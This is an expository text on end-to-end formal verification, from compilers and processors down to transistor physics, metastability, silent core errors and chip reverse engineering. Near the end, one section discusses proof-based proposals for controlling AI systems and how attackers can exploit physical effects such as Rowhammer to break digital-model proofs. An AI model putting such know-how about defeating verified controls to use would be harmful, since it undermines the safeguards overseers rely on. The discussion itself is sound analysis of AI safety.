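The argument is enough for the summing circuit because each state of the circuit has only one possible next state. A processor that responds to interrupts, which are signals that outside devices can send at any moment, may have several. Since a program has to allow everything its machine does, the verifier must then show that the instruction set allows everything the circuit can do, and that the source program allows everything the machine code can do. Because a subset of a subset is a subset, these results also combine to show that the source program allows everything the circuit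 can do.

The progress requirement must also hold at every layer. If the processor theorem left it out, a proof that the source program finishes would not show that the circuit does.

In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) closed a subtler gap of this kind for Silver, a processor they built as a target for CakeML. Silver sometimes has to wait for memory, so an instruction takes a varying number of clock cycles. Their processor theorem guarantees that, for any number of instructions, the circuit reaches the matching state after some number of clock cycles. It doesn't cover the cycles in between, so they needed a separate proof that nothing visible changes in any clock cycle after the program has stopped.

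### One definition for both sides

The intermediate state m has to mean the same thing in both theorems. Suppose the machine-code theorem uses an ADD that keeps the low eight bits, while the processor theorem uses an ADD that stops at 255. Both theorems can be true, but the circuit then outputs 255 for input 23, while the source program with wrapping integers outputs 20. The two proofs can't be combined, and the reason wouldn't be clear from a manual that described ADD only as "addition".

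*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) identifies such subtly different assumptions as a source of bugs between layers, and recommends proving both layers against the same formal model of their interface. A proof assistant, a program for writing proofs that checks each step, makes this requirement hard to evade because it will not combine two theorems that rely on different definitions of the interface. Erbsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, adds that the final theorem should not mention the internal interfaces. A mistake in an internal definition then can't make the final theorem wrong, although it may make the theorem impossible to prove.

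Sometimes the two sides differ, and the verifier has to add a layer. For example, a compiler may emit multiply instructions for a processor that has no multiplier. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala wrote a routine for this case. It takes over when the processor reaches an instruction it doesn't support, and it computes the product in software. They proved, down to the routine's machine code, that the processor and the routine together behave like a processor with multiplication in hardware.

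It takes work to write a single definition of an instruction set that suits proofs about both compilers and processors. Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, wrote one for RISC-V and tried it in both kinds of proof. On the compiler side, they proved that RISC-V code for accessing an array is equivalent to the same operation in the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. On the processor side, they proved that a circuit for integer arithmetic computes what the definition prescribes. These proofs cover far less than a whole compiler and a whole processor.

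The parts of a system can each be verified without a proof that connects them. CertiCoq compiles the language of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to C, and the verified compiler CompCert can then compile the C code. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) reports that CertiCoq's components have proofs, but that the end-to-end theorem is still in progress.

### The first stacks

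In 1989, Bevier, Hunt, Moore and Young published an early attempt at a complete chain, usually known as the Computational Logic stack. According to Lööw and colleagues, it included a verified processor and two verified compilers for it, one for a Pascal-like language and one for a Lisp-like one. A later version used the FM9001 processor, which was made into a physical chip. The project translated the verified design into a netlist format belonging to the manufacturer LSI Logic, which fabricated it on a gate array, a chip with ready-made gates that the maker connects to order.

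Moore, one of the stack's main architects, later called the compilers' languages "too simple to be of practical use". The languages had no way to read input or write output, for example. The compilers also couldn't run on the stack, so translating a program still required another computer.

The Verisoft project of the 2000s had a much more ambitious processor, VAMP, which works on several instructions at once and can execute them out of order. Lööw and colleagues point out that the proof did not extend to the circuit description used to configure the hardware. An unverified tool produced that description. The project also had a compiler for a C-like language. Its developers verified the code generator, about 1,500 lines, but not the parts that read the source text and handle input and output.

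The term "verified processor" can therefore refer to proofs that stop at quite different levels of description. Each of these projects proved its design correct down to some level, then relied on an unverified translation from there to hardware.

### CakeML on Silver

Silver is a simpler processor than VAMP. It handles one 32-bit instruction at a time, in order. But Lööw and colleagues proved its design correct down to Verilog, a language engineers commonly use to describe circuits, and connected this proof to the proof of a realistic compiler.

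Their main example is a program that counts words. They first used the logic of the proof assistant HOL to define the number of words in a text. A tool turned the definition into a CakeML program and proved that the two agree. They then ran the compiler inside the proof assistant by applying the compiler's definition step by step. This gave them the bytes of machine code and a theorem that the compiler produces exactly these bytes from this program, so they did not have to trust any running copy of the compiler. Combining this theorem with the general theorem that the compiler is correct gave them a theorem about how the machine code behaves.

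That theorem held only if the machine met a long list of conditions. The code and data had to be in the right places, four registers had to describe the available memory, and the system calls (the routines a program uses for input and output) had to behave as CakeML requires. Earlier users of CakeML on ordinary processors had to trust an operating system to meet these conditions. Silver runs without one, so Lööw and colleagues wrote the system calls in machine code and proved them correct, using the same definition of the instruction set as for the program.

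The final theorem applies when the Verilog design starts with memory containing the word-counting code, the system calls and an input of at most about 5 megabytes, and the surrounding hardware responds as modeled. Under these conditions, the processor eventually halts and stays halted. If it reports success, it has written the correct word count. Otherwise, it has run out of memory, and what it has written is the beginning of the correct output, possibly nothing.

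The exception for memory is unavoidable because CakeML source programs have unlimited memory and real machines don't. But a machine that always reported running out of memory would satisfy the theorem. Pancake is a language for low-level software whose compiler reuses the lower part of CakeML's. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), Pancake's compiler theorem instead assumes that the machine code has enough stack space, the memory it uses for function calls, and guarantees that the code then has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the source program. Somebody still has to show that the stack space is sufficient.

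Joining the layers also exposed mistakes. When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver met CakeML's conditions, they found that the conditions on address alignment contradicted one another. The published top-level theorem about the compiler already contained this contradiction. Because no machine could meet the conditions, the theorem was true but didn't apply to any machine. The contradiction was easy to fix.

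The first programs Lööw and colleagues tried on Silver stopped at once, because the memory layout and the startup code were slightly wrong and the code's own startup checks failed. These failures were consistent with the compiler theorem because they counted as running out of memory, which the theorem allows. They changed the startup code so that it can no longer fail in this way.

They ran the result on an FPGA, a chip whose gates and connections the user sets by loading a file. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines took a few seconds. The compiler itself also ran on Silver, which would not have been possible with the Computational Logic stack, but it took around four hours to compile a one-line program, compared with two to three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

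### Two systems on RISC-V

Erbsen and colleagues objected that earlier projects had made the task easier by inventing simplified instruction sets, restricting the application's interaction with the world and using unrealistic input and output. The description fits Silver, which has its own instruction set and reads input that is already in memory when it starts.

*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that controls a lightbulb in response to commands sent over a network. The team first built it from a commercial RISC-V chip and C code compiled with GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written in Coq, and showed that each new part worked with the conventional version of the other. These tests provide a check that a proof can't. If the verified processor and the verified compiler shared the same misreading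 of the RISC-V manual, they would still work together, but the compiler's code might well fail on somebody else's chip.

In the finished version of 2021, the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor are one mathematical object in Coq, and one theorem guarantees that the whole has the specified behavior.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) extended the software side in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*. Their server stores a single bit and flips it when it receives a network message that proves its sender's identity. They verified some parts as mathematical functions, some as C-like programs and some directly as machine code, then combined the proofs into a single theorem about machine code, network packets and the elliptic-curve mathematics that the cryptography relies on. The theorem covers all the software on the machine but nothing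 below the machine code.

A server isn't supposed to halt, so a guarantee like the word counter's would make no sense. Erbsen's thesis states the result for an Ethernet server as "always eventually", meaning that however long the machine has been running, there will be a later moment when the record of its inputs and outputs satisfies the specification.

### An operating system in 2026

The largest of these proofs starts from bytes that an ordinary compiler produced. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel used for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The kernel runs on several processor cores at once and must handle interrupts and power failures at any moment. Its programmers did not design it with proof in mind.

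The main theorem concerns what a user sees on the console. If somebody types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a listed set of error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that must survive a restart. For programs without a proof, xv6 offers a restricted mode in which they can print anything but can't damage the kernel.

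The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or more than 180 lines for each instruction in the kernel, though the total includes the proofs about user programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days, including the time to develop the method. They designed the proof's structure and the intermediate specifications, and AI agents wrote much of the proof. The two researchers did not have to read what the agents wrote, because the proof assistant checks it. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel.

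They worked directly on the bytes, so they did not have to trust the compiler, and their theorem does not refer to C. They proved that the machine code meets a specification of its behavior, which is different from proving that it implements the C program and is often more useful.

The theorem limits what the system may output but does not require any output, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, to check that it does respond. They have not proved that one process can't learn another's data. The theorem applies only to machines whose memory behaves as in their model, which permits some reordering of reads and writes by different cores, so it does not cover a chip that reorders them more freely.

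They model all of the hardware and do not prove that any circuit behaves as the models describe. They took the description of a processor core from RISC-V International's official specification and wrote the models of shared memory and devices themselves.

### The trusted base

Lööw and colleagues observe that, apart from the proof checker, only the top and bottom of a chain need to be trusted, because proofs connect everything in between. Silver's instruction set is an internal layer, so an error in its definition could not make the word counter's theorem false. In the xv6 proof, however, the instruction set is the bottom layer, so an undetected bug in its specification could make the theorem wrong about real chips. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V specification during their work.

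Even a correct specification must be expressed in the proof assistant's language. Kan and Ertel note that the tool that translates the official RISC-V specification into Rocq has not been proved correct. They avoided the tool by writing their own definition directly in Rocq, but this means they rely on having read the standard correctly. They tested the definition by running the official RISC-V test suites on a simulator derived from it, which revealed several subtle misreadings.

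The specification is the top layer. If it only required the summing chip to output some byte, the proof would be easy and worthless. A specification with the wrong formula is less dangerous, because the proof will usually fail if someone other than the specification's author wrote the program. People have to read the final theorem and decide whether it is what they wanted, which is much easier when it is only about inputs and outputs.

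The proof checker is itself a program and can have flaws. *Developments in Formal Proofs*, a 2014 survey, gives an example. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a deliberately small core, runs on OCaml, a language that at the time let a program change a piece of text in place. Somebody could therefore prove one theorem and then edit it to state another. The developers of CakeML responded by verifying such a core in their own language, which doesn't have this loophole, and their compiler can extend the guarantee to machine code. The checker used for those proofs still has to be trusted. Checking them again with a second, independently written checker would make an undetected error less likely.

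Circuit synthesis tools sit below the verified design and turn a description in a language such as Verilog into a netlist or a file for an FPGA. For Silver, Lööw and colleagues trust that their mathematical version of Verilog agrees with the commercial tool Vivado, that Vivado has no relevant bugs, and that their own program prints the design correctly as text. They used only a small, uncontroversial part of Verilog to make errors less likely.

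Verified tools can move this boundary to a lower layer. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) presents a compiler with a proof that it translates circuit designs correctly, but an unverified OCaml program does the final conversion to Verilog. The output of any such tool is still a description, which somebody has to turn into a chip.

The theorem also has conditions about how the machine starts and what surrounds it. In the Silver experiments, a second processor on the same board, running Linux and a Python script, loaded the memory and passed on the output. If an error in the script put the wrong bytes in memory, the theorem would not apply. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and could have used something much simpler.

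These proofs don't cover fabrication. A factory can connect two wires that the netlist keeps apart, or somebody can alter the design before it reaches the factory. Even a chip with every wire in the right place carries voltages, while the circuit definitions at the bottom of these proofs contain only zeros and ones. Applying the proofs to a real chip therefore requires the physical assumption that each gate turns its input voltages into the right output voltage before the next clock tick.

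## Showing from physics that a circuit computes with bits

The proofs about Silver and similar computers assume that gates take bits as input and output bits. A real gate receives a voltage, which can have any value from ground to the supply, and takes time to respond. To apply the proofs to a chip, a verifier has to show under what conditions the chip's gates behave as the proofs assume.

### Noise margins

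In the written claim about the summing chip, anything above 2 volts counts as 1 and anything below 0.8 volts counts as 0. These limits come from TTL, an old family of 5-volt logic chips. TTL uses bipolar transistors, which work differently from the n-channel and p-channel transistors described earlier. CMOS uses those transistors, and it became an alternative to TTL as CMOS chips got faster, according to Hackaday's *Gates to FPGAs TTL Electrical Properties* (2015).

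TTL is stricter about the voltages a gate sends than about those it receives.

| | For a 0 | For a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A gate must send | at most 0.4 V | at least 2.4 V |
| A gate must accept | anything up to 0.8 V | anything from 2.0 V |

The difference of 0.4 volts in each column is the noise margin. Suppose a gate outputs 2.4 volts and interference on the wire lowers it by 0.3. The 2.1 volts that reach the next gate still register as a 1, and that gate outputs a voltage that again meets the stricter limits. Engineers call such a gate restoring. If each component passed on the voltage it received, a loss of 0.3 volts per stage would add up to 3 volts after ten stages.

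Restoration depends on the shape of the curve that relates a gate's output voltage to its input voltage. Analog Devices' *ADALM2000 Activity*, a laboratory exercise, derives the curve for a TTL inverter by slowly raising the input. A small change in the input hardly affects the output near either end of the curve, but the output falls steeply in between. Designers therefore forbid input voltages between 0.8 and 2.0 volts and don't guarantee how a gate will behave if it receives one. A gate that receives valid voltages must produce valid voltages. Singapore University of Technology and Design's *Digital Abstraction* describes this rule, the static discipline, as a contract that makes digital circuits predictable.

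The contract applies only once the gate has had time to settle. A clock running at 100 megahertz ticks every 10 nanoseconds. If the slowest path between two registers takes 7 nanoseconds and the receiving register needs a steady input for 1 nanosecond before the tick, 2 nanoseconds remain. Heat and a low supply voltage usually slow the gates and use up some of that time, so the claim about the chip limits both.

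If all registers hold valid voltages at one tick, and every gate satisfies its contract, then valid voltages reach all the registers before the next tick. By induction, the registers hold valid voltages at every later tick, so a verifier doesn't have to track the voltages between ticks.

A noise margin makes errors rare but can't rule them out, because electrical noise has no fixed maximum. If every gate sends the weakest voltage allowed, and the noise on each wire follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 millivolts, a disturbance must exceed eight standard deviations to use up the 400-millivolt margin. The probability of this is about 6 in 10¹⁶ per reading. A chip that reads 1,000 wires 100 million times a second would then misread a wire about once every 4.5 hours on average, if the noise at each reading is independent. With a standard deviation of 40 millivolts, the average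 wait would be about 42,000 years.

### Proofs from transistor equations

Designers usually check a gate with a circuit simulator, which calculates the voltages for one starting state and one set of inputs at a time. A proof has to cover every state and input that the contract allows.

Hanna (2000), in *Reasoning about analog-level implementations of digital systems*, describes a transistor by the combinations of voltages and currents that may occur at its terminals. The description can include combinations that never occur in a real transistor, but it should not leave out any that do. A gate is correct if its output is right for every combination that its transistors and wiring allow. Hanna used this approach to derive the conditions under which TTL gates work correctly and can be connected to one another. Currents matter because each TTL input draws current from the gate that drives it,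 so a gate that drives too many inputs can no longer hold its output in the valid range.

In *Formal Verification of Analog Designs using MetiTarski*, Denman, Akbarpour and colleagues object that early work of this kind, including Hanna's verification of a NOT gate, cannot be automated and so doesn't suit larger circuits. But in *Automatic Verification of Mixed-Level Logic Circuits*, Hanna (1998) had already described an automatic procedure for a wide class of specifications, which approximates the behavior of components with straight-line segments.

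Denman and colleagues also use straight-line approximations. They solve the simplified equations and use a theorem prover to check inequalities about the solution, for example that the current in an oscillator never exceeds a certain bound. They assume that the approximation is good enough in the region they study, so their theorem is strictly about the simplified circuit.

#### A toggle described by its voltages

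*Circuit Level Verification of a High-Speed Toggle* (Yan and Greenstreet, 2007) included the approximation error in the proof. A toggle is a circuit whose output changes once per clock cycle, producing 0101 and so on. The rock warming in the sun went through the same sequence once, while the proof about the toggle covers every clock signal within stated limits.

Their model treats each transistor as a source of current that depends on the voltages at its terminals. They took the currents from simulations of a 1.8-volt manufacturing process with 180-nanometer features. The voltage on a wire changes at a rate equal to the net current flowing into the wire divided by its capacitance, which is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. The whole toggle has seven such voltages.

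Yan and Greenstreet specify a clock signal by plotting its voltage against the voltage's rate of change. A signal that goes low, rises, stays high and falls traces a loop on this plot. They require the loop to stay within a ring-shaped region called Brockett's annulus. The edges of the region limit the low and high voltages and how quickly or slowly the signal can rise and fall. The signal may vary slightly while it is low or high, but once it starts to rise, it must keep rising until it is high. Infinitely many signals satisfy these conditions.

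The specification requires the toggle to go through its own cycle once for every two clock cycles, and its output also to stay inside such a ring. The digital behavior comes from how the paths cycle, so the verifier doesn't have to divide the whole space of voltages into zeros and ones. Greenstreet used the same idea in an earlier proof about a toggle, in *Verifying Safety Properties of Differential Equations*.

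Yan and Greenstreet's program, Coho, calculates a region that contains every state the circuit can reach. The circuit's equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so within each small neighborhood Coho replaces them with linear equations plus an error allowance large enough to cover the difference. It stores the seven-dimensional region as a set of two-dimensional projections, which are easier to calculate with. Both simplifications keep every reachable state, though they may add unreachable ones. So if the region contains no bad state, the modeled circuit can't reach one.

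The proof divides the toggle's cycle into four phases, one for each rise or fall of the clock over two clock cycles. Each phase starts from a box of possible voltages, and Coho calculates a box that contains all the possible voltages at the end of the phase. Each ending box fits inside the next phase's starting box, and the last phase's ending box fits inside the first phase's starting box. The circuit therefore repeats its cycle for as long as the clock runs.

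The output signal is clean enough to serve as the clock for another toggle. A chain of toggles, each running at half the speed of the one before, is a binary counter, and Yan and Greenstreet's result covers a chain of any length.

Their model includes leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor when it should be off. The proof did not work until the circuit had keepers, extra transistors that hold a wire at its voltage. With a model of perfect switches, this problem would not have appeared. *Circuit Level Verification of a High-Speed Toggle* argues for continuous models because transistors with features of 65 nanometers or less no longer act as ideal switches.

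The toggle proof took a lot of manual work. Two months later, Yan and Greenstreet (2008), in *Faster Projection Based Methods for Circuit Level Verification*, presented a faster version of the method and described it as practical. Calculating the reachable voltages of a whole processor this way would still be too much work, so it makes more sense to verify cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. One proof about a cell can cover every copy that receives the inputs, load and supply voltage the proof assumes. Interference between neighboring wires and noise on the shared power supply can violate those assumptions, so someone has to check for both across the whole chip.

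The clock needs its own proof. A digital phase-locked loop is a circuit that brings its own oscillation into step with a reference signal. In *Integrating SMT with Theorem Proving for Analog/Mixed-Signal Circuit Verification*, Peng and Greenstreet proved that one such loop does this from any starting state. They used an automatic solver to prove the inequalities and a proof assistant to combine them by induction.

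### Metastability

A flip-flop can store a bit in a loop of two inverters, each feeding the other. The loop has two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1, and a balance point between them at which both inverters put out an intermediate voltage. A valid input pushes the loop well to one side. If the input changes just as the clock ticks, the loop may end up near the balance point and stay there for a while, a condition called metastability. Any flip-flop will become metastable if its input changes at exactly the wrong moment (Ginosar 2011, *Metastability and Synchronizers*).

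#### Why better engineering doesn't remove it

Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, proved that the difficulty is unavoidable for a closely related device. An arbiter has two buttons and must report, within a fixed time, which one somebody pressed first. If the presses are very close together, either answer is acceptable.

The proof assumes that the device behaves the same way each time and that its components have finite gain, meaning that a small difference in its state can grow only at a limited rate. If we gradually change the gap between the two presses, from the left button clearly first to the right button clearly first, the answer must switch somewhere. So there are two gaps, differing by as little as we like, that produce opposite answers.

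In these two cases the arbiter starts in the same state and receives almost the same inputs, so its states differ by at most a constant times δ, the difference between the gaps. After both presses, the distance between the states can grow by a factor of at most e^(Lt) in time t, where L depends on the components. The states for opposite answers are a fixed distance apart, so if δ is small enough, the arbiter's states can't move far enough apart to give opposite answers by the deadline, which contradicts the specification.

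Branicky shows that an output meaning "I don't know" would not help. The arbiter would then have to decide between answering and giving that output, and the same argument applies to that decision.

The same calculation shows that the shortest possible waiting time for presses ε seconds apart grows in proportion to ln(1/ε). Branicky describes an idealized device that achieves this. A number x starts at 0 and rises at a rate of 1 while only the left button is down. Once both are down, x grows at a rate of L times its own value, and the device answers "left" when x reaches 1. If the presses are ε seconds apart, x equals ε when the second button goes down and takes another ln(1/ε)/L seconds to reach 1. If the right button comes first, x moves in the negative direction instead. Making the gap a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9/L seconds, but no finite wait is long enough for every gap.

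Branicky reports that Michael Mendler and Terry Stroup showed that even unlimited time doesn't make an arbiter perfectly reliable. For any device that obeys Newtonian physics and satisfies their assumptions about its inputs and outputs, some competing requests lead it to grant both. Branicky doubts that this result matters much in practice, because the small amount of noise in real devices would knock them off the balance point.

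#### Correct with probability 1

An ideal arbiter can't exist, but a designer has some choice about how a real one fails. *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (Mitchell 1996) studies arbiters that never grant both requests but may hang without deciding. For a simplified arbiter, Mitchell proved that the states from which it hangs forever form a set of lower dimension than the set of all its states, as a line does in a plane. A state chosen at random has probability 0 of being in that smaller set, so the arbiter eventually grants a request with probability 1, though there is no time by which it is certain to have done so.

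In *Verifying an Arbiter Circuit* (2008), Yan and Greenstreet used their transistor-level method to prove that an arbiter never grants both requests at the same time and that it answers an uncontested request within a bounded time. Branicky's theorem rules out such a bound for requests that arrive too close together.

*Oscillator Verification with Probability One* (2012) proves a similar limit for oscillators, the circuits that produce clock signals. No design starts oscillating from every initial condition, so a proof of correctness must include some notion of probability, and the best it can show is that failures have probability 0.

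#### The failure formula

Designers need to know how long metastability is likely to last. They usually pass an outside signal through a synchronizer, a row of flip-flops that gives each captured value extra time to settle before the rest of the circuit uses it. University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* gives the average time between failures for a single synchronizer, which with simpler symbols is

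mean time = e^(t/τ) / (T × f × g).

Here t is the time available for settling, f is the clock frequency, and g is the number of input changes per second. The constant τ measures how quickly the flip-flop moves away from its balance point, and the constant T measures how easily it gets close to that point.

We can understand the formula by treating T as a short window around each clock tick. Suppose T is 100 picoseconds, f is 100 megahertz and g is 10 million changes per second. The window takes up one hundredth of the 10-nanosecond clock period, so about 100,000 changes per second fall inside it. The imbalance in the flip-flop grows by a factor of e every τ seconds, just as x does in Branicky's device, and after time t a fraction e^(−t/τ) of the cases are still undecided. Multiplying 100,000 by this fraction gives the failures per second.

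The results depend very strongly on τ and t.

| Settling time | Mean time with τ = 50 ps | Mean time with τ = 60 ps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 81 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 2 nanoseconds | 75,000 years | 95 years |

An extra nanosecond of settling time turns a useless circuit into a very reliable one. But if the flip-flop is 20 percent slower at leaving its balance point, the mean time between failures falls from 75,000 years to 95. The flip-flop's constants vary with temperature and supply voltage, so a verifier can learn very little from a mean time given without operating conditions.

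The University of Washington's *Metastability* gives an example with a much slower flip-flop. Its mean time between failures drops from 25 million years at a clock frequency of 10 megahertz to 1.33 seconds at 20 megahertz. Doubling the frequency cuts the time the flip-flop has to settle from 95 to 45 nanoseconds, which raises the failure rate far more than the doubled number of clock ticks does.

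These figures are for one synchronizer. *Eleven Ways to Boost Your Synchronizer* (2014) describes chips with thousands of places where signals pass between parts that run on different clocks. If a chip has 1,000 such places and each fails on average once in 75,000 years, the chip fails about once in 75 years. A million such chips would have about 13,000 failures a year. For safety-critical products, *Variability in Multi-Stage Synchronizers* (2014) therefore calculates the probability that every unit in a production run gets through its lifetime without a failure. The calculation also accounts for manufacturing differences that make some flip-flops slower than others.

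A circuit can sometimes keep metastability from spreading. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs a 0 even if the voltage on the other input is in the forbidden range. In *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, Friedrichs, Lenzen and Függer (2016) propose using such masking instead of waiting for the signal to settle. They don't claim to remove metastability, since no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect it with certainty.

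The claim about the summing chip can avoid the problem at the input pins by requiring the input to stay steady around the tick that loads it. Branicky notes that synchronous inputs remove the difficulty, because the timing no longer varies continuously. Without this condition, the chip could load a wrong number even if every flip-flop settled at once. Suppose the input changes from 3 (00000011) to 4 (00000100). If the tick comes after the new 1 arrives but before the two old 1s disappear, register A loads 7 (00000111). The machine then correctly adds the numbers from 7 down to 1 and outputs 28.

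A claim about the physical chip should therefore include a failure rate as well as operating limits. For example, the claim could be that fewer than one run in 10¹² gives a wrong output within those limits, if the input is steady for 5 nanoseconds before and after the loading tick.

### Silent errors in working computers

Noise and metastability can affect even a chip without defects, but other errors come from defects in individual chips. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, describe "mercurial" processor cores at Google, which usually work but occasionally produce wrong results without warning. They attribute the errors to minor manufacturing defects. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines, and Facebook reported a similar rate.

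At three bad cores per 5,000 machines, a data center with 100,000 machines would have 60 bad cores. We can't infer from this count how likely any particular result is to be wrong, because a bad core may give right answers nearly all the time. The count also leaves out defective cores that nobody has noticed.

Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Hochschild on a core that encrypted data wrongly, in a way that only the same core could reverse. An engineer might test encryption by encrypting a message, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original. This core would pass the test if it did both steps, and the fault would show only when the data was decrypted on another core.

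A proof about the processor's design can't reveal these cores, since they have the same design as the good ones. To find them, somebody has to test each core repeatedly, because the errors are intermittent. Hochschild and colleagues call for better ways to detect and isolate bad cores, and for software that can tolerate their errors.

### Whether a proof can be about a machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proofs concern models and never machines. This seems right as a claim about what theorems establish. The theorem about the summing circuit follows from definitions of gates and registers, and no definition can guarantee that a piece of silicon behaves as described.

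A theorem about a model can still apply to a physical machine. The summing theorem covers any object whose gates satisfy their contracts and whose memory starts with the right bytes. A verifier can investigate whether a particular chip meets both conditions. If it does, it will produce the right sums.

The proof is useful because its conditions are often much easier to check than its conclusion. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to test. But the adder may contain only a few kinds of gate, and engineers can measure how each kind behaves across its permitted range of voltages and temperatures. If the gates meet the conditions, the proof shows that the adder works for every pair of inputs.

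We can also calculate how uncertainty about the conditions affects our confidence in the conclusion. Suppose the theorem relies on 1,000 gates, and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of violating its contract during a run. The chance that at least one does is at most one in a thousand, whether or not the failures are independent. If all the other conditions hold, the chance that the chip gives a wrong output is also at most one in a thousand.

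Proofs about models have also predicted how real circuits fail. Branicky's theorem is about differential equations, but the metastability it predicts occurs in commercial flip-flops. The work on the toggle showed that leakage made keepers necessary. These proofs bear on real machines because their equations describe the relevant physics fairly well, which we can't assume of every model.

Fetzer's argument is a good reason to name the assumptions whenever we call a chip verified. It isn't a reason to value a proof less than testing alone, because we also need assumptions to conclude anything from tests about inputs or moments that nobody tested.

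### Proofs from physics for AI safety

There is a similar dispute over proposals to control AI systems with proofs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend formal methods to physical devices, using designs whose safety follows from mathematical physics. They argue that the laws of physics constrain even a very capable AI, so a proof based on those laws would hold however clever the system became.

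One response to the proposal is that formal verification of hardware is not new. Researchers had published a system for it by the early 1980s, and Intel funded academic work on formal methods in the 1990s, after a division bug in its Pentium processor. Omohundro replies that chip companies have concentrated on the correctness of digital circuits, while attackers can also exploit the circuits' underlying physics.

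Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. A program that reads rows of memory in certain patterns can flip bits in neighboring rows that it never writes to. In the usual digital model, a stored bit changes only when something writes to it, so a valid proof based on that model may not apply to the chip. He suggests modeling the memory's electromagnetic and material physics, proving which access patterns are dangerous, and translating programs into equivalent ones that avoid them.

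Writing such proofs may soon be easier than making sure that the equations for a memory chip include every effect that matters. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 shows that AI agents can already write very long proofs for a proof assistant to check, but that check doesn't cover whether the equations are complete. Yan and Greenstreet's toggle had only seven changing quantities, while a memory chip has billions of cells, and an attacker needs only one interaction between cells that the equations omit.

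Attackers also make it harder to use probabilities. The failure formula for synchronizers assumes that input changes are unrelated to the clock, so in the earlier example only one in a hundred falls inside the dangerous window. If an attacker could time every change to fall inside it, failures would be 100 times as frequent, and the mean time between them would drop from 75,000 years to 750. More precise timing would reduce it further. A proof meant to hold against an attacker therefore has to cover the worst inputs the attacker can produce, rather than rely on the average failure rate under random inputs.

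## Reading the circuit and the memory of an existing machine

A proof about the summing circuit applies to a particular chip only if the chip contains that circuit and its memory holds the seven bytes. The label on the package is poor evidence for either. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) recalls investigating a batch of faulty memory cards. He surveyed cards that all carried the same brand and capacity, dissolved their cases with acid, and found that they were built in many different ways.

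### From silicon to a netlist

A chip's transistors lie beneath layers of metal wiring. Short vertical connections called vias link the layers. An electron microscope shows only the surface, so technicians have to take the chip apart from the top down. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026) describes the procedure in a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering.

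The technicians first remove the package, usually with acid if it is plastic. They often cut straight through one chip, because the cut edge shows each layer's thickness and material. They then etch or polish away the layers of another chip, photographing each layer before they remove it. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at exactly the right depth. If they go too far, they destroy part of the next layer and need a new chip.

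The microscope covers only a small area at a time, so a scan consists of many overlapping images, up to 1,000 according to *CRESS* (2026). Software aligns neighboring images where they overlap, then aligns the layers so that every via meets the wires it connects.

The software then has to separate wires from background on the metal layers. On the transistor layer, it looks for standard cells by comparing parts of the image with a library of reference pictures. If no library exists, it can search for recurring patterns, or identify individual transistors and work out which gate they form. Finally, it follows the wires and vias from gate to gate and produces the netlist.

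Mistakes are common in tracing wires from chip images, because a speck of dust can hide a connection and two close wires can look like one. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *SAMSEM*, adapted a general image-recognition model from Meta to trace wires and tested it on images of 14 chips. They counted only errors that change the circuit, such as broken, merged, missing or invented wires. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72 percent on new images of those chips and 5.53 percent on the other seven. The best earlier method they could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25 percent on chips it had not been trained on. Training on all 14 chips lowered the model's error rate to 0.62 percent.

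This is a large improvement, but if we read 0.62 percent as the error rate per wire, a chip with 100,000 wires would still yield 620 wrong connections. Even one wrong connection can make the simulation of a working chip fail. For example, if the software misses part of the wire that carries the top bit of the summing chip's adder, the simulated chip can fail just like the chip whose top adder bit was stuck at 0. People therefore still have to check and correct the results. Before the software can trace the wires, preparing and photographing the chip can take weeks to months.

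### From gates to registers

A netlist shows how the gates are connected, but not which flip-flops form register A. To find a register, analysts look for flip-flops that share a load wire, lie close together on the chip, and receive their inputs through similar logic. In the summing chip, eight flip-flops that load at the same time and take their inputs from an adder are probably register B. The adder also reveals the order of the bits, because its lowest input bit can affect every output bit through carrying, while its highest input bit affects only the highest output bit.

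An analyst who guesses that a group of gates is an adder can check the guess exactly. A program feeds the same inputs to the group and to a known adder, and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that gives 1 only when they differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates give 1. If it proves that none exists, the group is an adder. For eight-bit numbers the analyst could instead try all 65,536 pairs of inputs, but 64-bit numbers have too many pairs to try, so the analyst needs the solver.

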